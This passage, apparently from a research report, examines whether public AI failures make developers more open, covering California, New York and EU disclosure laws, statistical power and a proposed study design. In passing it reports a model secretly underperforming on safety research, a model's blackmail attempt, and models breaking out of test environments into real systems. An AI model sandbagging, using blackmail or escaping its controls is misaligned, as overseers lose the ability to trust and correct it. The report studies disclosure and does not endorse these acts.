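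Missing risk test results are also ambiguous. A company might not publish them because it fears liability, because rivals would quote bad results in a sales pitch, or because it released the model before it finished testing. Anthropic's worry that publicising security incidents would help attackers and alarm customers is partly about security and partly commercial, although the test assigns such incidents to failures.

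### What the law now requires

From 2026, it is harder to tell whether public failures make developers more open or more secretive, because the law requires them to publish some information. Stanford HAI notes that California and the European Union (EU) have passed laws requiring transparency about the risks of the most advanced models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What developers must publish | What they must report to the authorities | When it applies |
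|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework for managing catastrophic risks; a report with each new frontier model, which for large developers includes a summary of risk assessments | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
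| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary of training data; for signatories of the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed | Technical documentation on request; for signatories, safety reports on the riskiest models and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's law applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those above the same revenue threshold.

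Much of the information these laws require never reaches the public. Californian developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without the companies' names. Developers may also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, so the law permits much of the secrecy that comes from competition.

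Wan and colleagues point out that the European AI Act also requires little public disclosure from these developers, apart from a summary of training data, which they must publish whether or not they have signed the Code. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the rest of their documentation. By late 2025, seven of the 13 developers in the Index had signed the Code in full, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed.

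OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of a disclosure made for legal reasons. It describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over its models. OpenAI states that the document meets its legal duties, serving as its framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Code. A reader who didn't know this might mistake it for a sign of new openness after a difficult year. The company keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

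The section on manipulation could be especially misleading because it is easy to connect with the ChatGPT update that flattered users. But the Code requires developers to address the risk of harmful manipulation, and Wan and colleagues attribute the risk's appearance in Google's safety framework to the Code. OpenAI defines the risk mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference, calls its approach "exploratory", and does not set out levels of danger for it as it does for cyberattacks and weapons.

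Future increases in Index scores will need the same caution. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise from the 2026 edition onwards because of the European summary, and they designed their indicators to match the official template. OpenAI scored only one upstream point, so even a basic summary could raise its score noticeably. The increase will probably be uneven, because models on sale before 2 August 2025, including all 13 flagships in the last edition, have until August 2027 to comply. A company that replaces its flagship early may therefore seem to become more open than one that does not.

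Comparing developers with and without failures would not remove this problem, because the new laws impose their strictest duties on large companies with the most powerful models, and these companies are also the most likely to have prominent failures. If their scores rise faster than those of smaller developers after 2026, the result will look like support for the openness hypothesis even if no company has changed its attitude. Before 2026, the main confounders biased the comparison in the opposite direction, towards secrecy.

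We also cannot assume that a document exists just because a law requires one. xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card in July 2026, six months after the Californian law took effect. This does not prove that xAI broke the law, since a developer may publish the required information in another document and the law covers only models above the threshold.

Public accounts of ordinary failures remain voluntary. The Californian law addresses catastrophes, and OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. ChatGPT's flattery, Gemini's historical images and Grok's praise of Hitler were far below that level. OpenAI promises to investigate the root cause of safety incidents and report to the authorities where the law requires it. It says it may write a retrospective if one is needed, but does not promise to publish it.

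California's definition of a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI reported related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which had secretly done worse work on safety research. It is far from clear that the law applied, and if it did, it would have required only a confidential notice. But a company that has to tell the state about an incident has less to lose by making it public, so even a voluntary post-mortem from 2026 may be partly due to the law.

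### Did failures help to bring about the laws?

If public failures persuaded legislators to pass disclosure laws, the laws are an effect of those failures as well as a confounder. The failures would then have made the whole industry more open, although no developer had chosen to be. A comparison between developers would miss this effect, because the laws also apply to companies that never had a scandal.

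The dates largely rule out public failures as the original cause of the European rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the first failure on the list, Bard's mistake about a telescope. Legislators added the duties for foundation models during negotiations after the release of ChatGPT, and failures in 2023 may have made them more willing to do so. The Act became law in 2024. There is better evidence that the Index itself influenced the rules. According to Wan and colleagues, the first edition, with its low scores, contributed to the Act's transparency requirements, so legislators were responding at least partly to evidence of secrecy. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, was also one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the Code of Practice.

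California's SB 53 seems not to have been a response to chatbot scandals, although its timing is more suggestive of a link. The governor signed it in September 2025, after ChatGPT's flattery, Grok's antisemitic posts and the leak of Meta's rules on flirting with children. But the bill grew out of SB 1047, an earlier attempt to regulate the most powerful models, which he had vetoed a year before. SB 53 is also confined to disasters that kill dozens of people, whereas a law written in response to the scandals would probably have covered chatbots that flatter, insult or seduce their users.

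California passed such a law, SB 243, which covers companion chatbots. The bill was already before the legislature when parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, and the governor signed it that October. It requires operators to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

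## What a study would need to isolate the effect of a failure

If there were hundreds of developers, researchers could more easily separate the effect of a failure from the effects of competition, lawsuits and new laws, because they could compare companies that differed in little besides whether they had a public failure. Only nine developers have Index scores for both 2024 and 2025. Even if all nine had faced the same competition and laws, they would be too few for a study to detect an effect of any plausible size.

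### How large an effect nine developers could reveal

The more scores vary for other reasons, the larger an effect has to be before it stands out. The nine changes in score average −6.1 points, and their squared distances from that average add up to 3,433. This gives a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of

$$s = \sqrt{3433 \div (9 - 1)} = 20.7$$

The estimated effect is the average change of three developers minus the average change of the other six. Its standard error, roughly the amount by which chance typically throws the estimate off, is

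$$SE = 20.7 \times \sqrt{1/3 + 1/6} = 14.6$$

Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detects a real effect at least 80% of the time. To meet both standards, the true effect has to be at least about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the significance threshold plus 0.84 to exceed it in 80% of samples. With a standard error of 14.6 points, that is 2.8 × 14.6 = 41 points (calculated for this report, like the other calculations below without a cited source).

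An effect of 41 points would be larger than the average developer's score in 2025. If failures lowered developers' scores by 15 points, roughly the gap between the two groups, a study of this size would detect the drop less than one time in five. The lack of a statistically significant result is therefore not evidence that failures have no effect.

The calculation generously assumes that changes in score follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, that we know this spread exactly, and that no developer's change depends on another's. The spread is actually estimated from nine numbers, and allowing for that raises the detectable effect to about 48 points. IBM and Mistral account for 68% of the variation. Without them the standard deviation falls to 13.5, but a comparison of three developers with four could still reliably detect only effects of about 29 points or more.

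To detect a 15-point effect with the same spread in scores, a study would need 2 × (2.8 × 20.7 ÷ 15)² = 30 developers in each group. The Index has never scored more than 14 in total, and the industry doesn't have enough developers to fill both groups. A better study has to measure each developer more often and more consistently.

### Disclosure after failures in other industries

Studies of listed companies have larger samples and more regular documents. *The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms' Cybersecurity Disclosures* (D'Arcy and Basoglu, 2022) followed 381 American companies that had 678 data breaches between 2005 and 2018. It counted cybersecurity terms in their 8-K filings, which companies file within days of an important event, and controlled for size, finances, industry, year and the previous year's disclosures. A company used 0.64 more of these terms in a year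 with a breach, an increase equal to about a third of the overall average of 1.99.

That supports the openness hypothesis, though the count covers the whole year, so some of the terms may have appeared before the breach. The increase was also larger when more people than usual searched Google for the company in the days after the announcement, but only for breaches by outsiders, such as hackers. When the breach began inside the company, through an accident or a disgruntled employee, extra attention made no clear difference. D'Arcy and Basoglu explain that the public blames a company less for an outside attack, so the company has more to gain from talking about it. AI developers seem to behave similarly, since they report regularly on other people's misuse of their models but only occasionally on their own mistakes.

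A company can write more about a breach and still be evasive. *Corporate Data Breaches and Narrative Disclosures* examined the optimism, complexity and vagueness of annual reports around breaches from 2005 to 2019. Breached companies changed their language in the year of the breach and in the following years, which the paper interprets as strategic. For example, a company might write more optimistically to distract readers from the breach.

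Companies seem to become more secretive after an accounting restatement, in which they correct accounts they have already published. *Restatement Disclosures and Management Earnings Forecast* (Huang, Ettredge and Zhang, 2013) compared companies that restated their accounts with companies that did not. After a restatement, companies were less likely to publish quarterly earnings forecasts, and those that did published fewer and less precise ones.

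Researchers disagree about the quality of the forecasts that remain. The dissertation *Financial Restatements* found that they were timelier and more accurate than before, while *Management Guidance Pre- and Post-Restatement* (Gordon, Henry and colleagues, 2014) found that they were less accurate. Researchers also disagree about bias. Huang and colleagues found that forecasts became less optimistic, and Gordon and colleagues found that they became less pessimistic. A company can apparently disclose less without a consistent change in the quality of what it still discloses.

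The evidence on how shareholder lawsuits affect disclosure depends on which disclosures researchers count. Rogers and Van Buskirk studied 827 suits and found that companies published fewer and vaguer forecasts after being sued. The accuracy of those forecasts had not changed, which suggests that the companies were less willing to publish forecasts rather than less able to make them.

Evidence from later suits supports Lowry's objection that a sued company might drop only its optimistic forecasts. After 654 suits filed between 2001 and 2015, the number of forecasts fell overall, but the sued companies issued more warnings of bad news than similar companies did, and issued them earlier. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a system card with fewer boasts and more disclosures of known faults. That change could look like secrecy in a simple count of disclosures.

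The threat of a lawsuit may also have a different effect from an actual lawsuit. The American Accounting Association describes research on a 1999 court ruling that made shareholder suits harder to bring in the western United States. Researchers compared 467 companies there with 467 similar companies elsewhere, from four years before the ruling to four years after. The companies under the ruling issued fewer forecasts, then became more likely to issue them after a later legal change made suits easier to bring. This fits the idea that companies disclose bad news early to avoid being sued. The design is stronger than most because no company chose when the court would rule.

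The motives in these studies apply fairly well to AI developers, who also worry about blame, lawsuits and public attention, but the conditions that made the studies possible are mostly absent in AI development.

| Condition | Breaches, restatements and lawsuits | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Hundreds | About a dozen |
| How failures become known | State laws require notice of many breaches; restatements and lawsuits are public | Mostly through users, journalists or the developer itself |
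| Regular disclosures | Quarterly and annual filings, earnings forecasts | Model cards, on dates the developer chooses |
| Main audience | Investors | Users, customers, regulators and critics |
| Cost of disclosing to rivals | Often modest | High for data, computing and training methods |

The last row matters most for the direction of the effect. A company that adds a paragraph on cyber risk reveals little to competitors. An increase in such paragraphs after breaches is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would publish more about training after a scandal. It is a better guide to what they might publish about safeguards.

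### Studies of AI companies so far

The closest attempt for AI appears to be Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of incidents with securities filings. In 845 of their 1,901 incidents, the company had already warned of that type of risk and did so again in its next filing. It left the warning unchanged in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it changed the text without adding anything about the risk. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Allmendinger and colleagues also cite Chincholikar and Chawla, who found incident-specific disclosure in 1.3% of the cases they traced.

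These results are good evidence that securities filings rarely respond to particular incidents. They don't isolate the effect of an incident on openness in general, because the study has no matched group of companies without an incident. The sample also omits important companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

A study needs a comparison group because AI disclosures have grown so fast. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, the share reporting AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to the Conference Board (2025), a business research group. If none of them stopped, (72 − 12) ÷ (100 − 12) = 68% of the companies that were silent in 2023 had begun to report such risks by 2025. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyses how companies describe AI risks in their filings,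 but it does not track what they change after an incident.

### A feasible design

A better study would begin with a dated archive of every public version of each developer's model cards, usage policies and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot). Web archives hold many of the older versions, though with gaps, and researchers can save new ones as they appear. The archive would show what a developer said just before a failure, even if the developer has since rewritten the page. It would not include what developers tell only their customers or the authorities.

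Researchers would then answer the same questions about each developer every month, using only these public documents. Keeping the questions the same would avoid the problem that the Index created when it replaced most of its indicators in 2025. Ignoring company reports would also stop a developer from gaining points just by putting more work into its answers. Some questions will become outdated as models change, so the team should score new ones separately and leave the old score unchanged.

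Scoring 12 developers on 40 questions every month for four years would require 40 × 12 × 48 = 23,040 answers. The Index team scored 1,300 in 2025, in an edition that Wan and colleagues say took a year. The larger number is manageable because most documents don't change from one month to the next, and an AI model could do the first round of scoring. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude models to label 9,001 incidents and passages from more than 18,000 filings. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed with a person's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, higher than the 0.75 estimated for the Index's two human scorers. Labelling a type of harm may be easier than judging whether a disclosure is sufficient, so people would need to check a larger share of the scores.

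The scorers should not know when the failures happened. Someone who expects a developer to become defensive after a scandal may judge its next model card more harshly. Researchers can remove dates and show the versions in random order, but the text will sometimes reveal the date. A card with a new test for sycophancy, for example, comes after people began to worry about sycophancy, and an AI scorer trained on news reports may recognise the episode. Asking scorers to guess whether each document came before or after a failure would at least measure how well the blinding worked.

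### Which failures, and compared with whom

The timing of a failure should be unrelated to the developer's disclosure plans. This is why *Hacking Corporate Reputations* studies data breaches, which arguably damage a company's reputation while being plausibly unrelated to its other characteristics. Many AI failures do not meet this standard. Bard made a mistake about a telescope in the advertisement that introduced it, and Grok praised Hitler days before xAI released Grok 4. Around a launch, a developer publishes new documents and millions of people try a new product, so scores and failures can be correlated without either causing the other.

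The leak of Meta's rules on flirting with children is a better candidate, since a leaker and a reporter determined when the rules became public. The main analysis should exclude failures that a developer revealed in its own system card, such as Claude's blackmail attempt. Even a failure that surprised the developer may have a cause that also affects disclosure, such as a year of cuts to the company's safety staff. A long series of scores from before the failure may reveal a decline that had already begun.

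The study would then need to compare each affected developer with others that have similar products, customers and legal duties. If the failure involved a consumer chatbot, the comparison group would ideally be two other consumer chatbot developers that had no failure in the six months before or after it, and whose scores had moved in parallel with the affected developer's over the previous year. This would account for much of the difference between companies like OpenAI and companies like IBM. But few developers will qualify, and the best matches will often be direct rivals, which are also the most likely to react to the failure.

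The study would also need to measure three outcomes separately: candour about the failure, disclosure on the same subject, and general openness. Candour would be the developer's score on the five-question checklist for post-mortems, taken at fixed times such as 30 and 90 days after the failure. General openness would be the monthly score, excluding any questions on the subject of the failure. After ChatGPT's flattery, for example, a new sycophancy test would count as disclosure on the same subject, not as general openness. Separate scores would show if a developer explained its failure well but published less about its training data. Scorers would still be judging what a developer says, so a fluent but false account could score well.

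The team should publish its list of failures, comparison groups and time windows before scoring anything, because the results from the Index data depended heavily on which developers were chosen.

All this would make the study more sensitive, but by less than one might hope. Counting the 2026 test incidents once for each company, the failures listed earlier number 15 at six developers. Suppose that scores on fixed questions typically change by 10 points over six months for unrelated reasons (the standard deviation), and that each failure has two comparisons. Failures at the same developer also resemble one another. With an average of 2.5 per developer and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (2.5 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.75. The standard error is then

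$$SE = 10 \times \sqrt{(1/15 + 1/30) \times 1.75} = 4.2$$

and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is 2.8 × 4.2 = 12 points. That is far better than 41, but the 10 points and the correlation are guesses, and the result is optimistic because the same few comparison developers would appear repeatedly. Excluding failures near a launch would leave fewer cases and raise the figure again. A modest effect of 5 points would remain out of reach until more failures had occurred.

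### When one failure affects every developer

Rivals' reactions could distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose that after a scandal the affected developer gains 10 points and its rivals, worried that they will be next, gain 6. The estimated effect would be only 4 points, even though the whole industry had become much more open. If the rivals instead became less open and lost 2 points, the estimate would be 12 points.

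Research on other industries supports both reactions. After BP's oil spill, other oil companies published more about their disaster plans. D'Arcy and Basoglu found the reverse for data breaches. In years when a company had no breach of its own, each breach at another company in its industry was associated with 0.08 fewer cybersecurity terms. There were about three such breaches in an average year, so the total was 0.24 fewer terms, or 12% of the average number of terms. The estimate for the years after 2011 alone was similar but not statistically significant.

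D'Arcy and Basoglu attribute the contrast to the kind of event. The oil spill threatened the reputation of a whole industry, so every company had to reassure people. Data breaches are frequent and rarely catastrophic, so a company can distance itself from a breached rival by saying little. They also found that once hackers had breached a company, it disclosed more as breaches at its peers increased.

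AI has had failures of both kinds. Rivals could treat ChatGPT's flattery as OpenAI's problem, although several of them published sycophancy tests in the following months. The 2026 incidents in which models entered real systems during tests are closer to the oil spill. The same thing happened at three developers within weeks, so any developer running similar tests would have to wonder whether it had happened in its own.

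One remedy is to measure the reactions of rivals separately, grouping direct competitors apart from more distant companies, such as makers of image generators. If openness changes most at the affected developer, less at its direct competitors and hardly at all at the distant companies, the failure's effect has probably spread to those competitors. But the distant companies are useful only because they differ from the affected developer, and those differences also make them poor comparisons. The failures are also too close together. The list has seven failures at four developers from April to August 2025, so it is hard to find a month in which no developer was reacting to one. And no comparison between developers can detect a reaction that is equally strong at all of them.

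### Failures that stay hidden

Every design so far depends on a list of failures, and companies influence what gets onto it. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyber-attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. The companies had disclosed the milder attacks and withheld the more severe ones. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, compared with 0.7% for a disclosed one. Investors may have been partly punishing the concealment, but they clearly thought the withheld attacks were worse news.

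Hidden failures would distort a study of AI developers in two ways. The study would include too many failures that companies found easy to admit, and some of the comparison developers would also have had failures. If a failure lowers openness by 10 points, and 30% of the comparison developers are reacting in the same way to hidden failures, the study will find a gap of only 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 points.

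Researchers could estimate how many failures are missing by comparing two independent searches. If journalists found 40 failures in a year, outside testers found 30, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The two groups together would have found 58 of these, leaving 42 missing. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The method assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is doubtful here, because both groups are more likely to find conspicuous failures, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate. The estimate would also exclude failures that only the developer's staff could notice, such as a fault in a model used inside the company.

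Compulsory reporting would make the list of failures depend less on companies' willingness to disclose them. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to report material AI incidents on Form 8-K, as it has required for cyber incidents, within four days, since 2023. Their examples include systematic model failures and errors that require remedies for many customers. Companies disclosed very little under the older, largely voluntary system for cyber incidents. D'Arcy and Basoglu cite a count of just five 8-K filings between 2005 and 2014 whose sole purpose was to announce a breach the public did not know about.

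Even a compulsory list of material incidents would leave out many of the failures that matter here, because "material" means important to a reasonable investor. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a single incident may be too small relative to Alphabet's revenue to require disclosure. An incident in which a chatbot told a student to die could make headlines around the world and still fall below that threshold.
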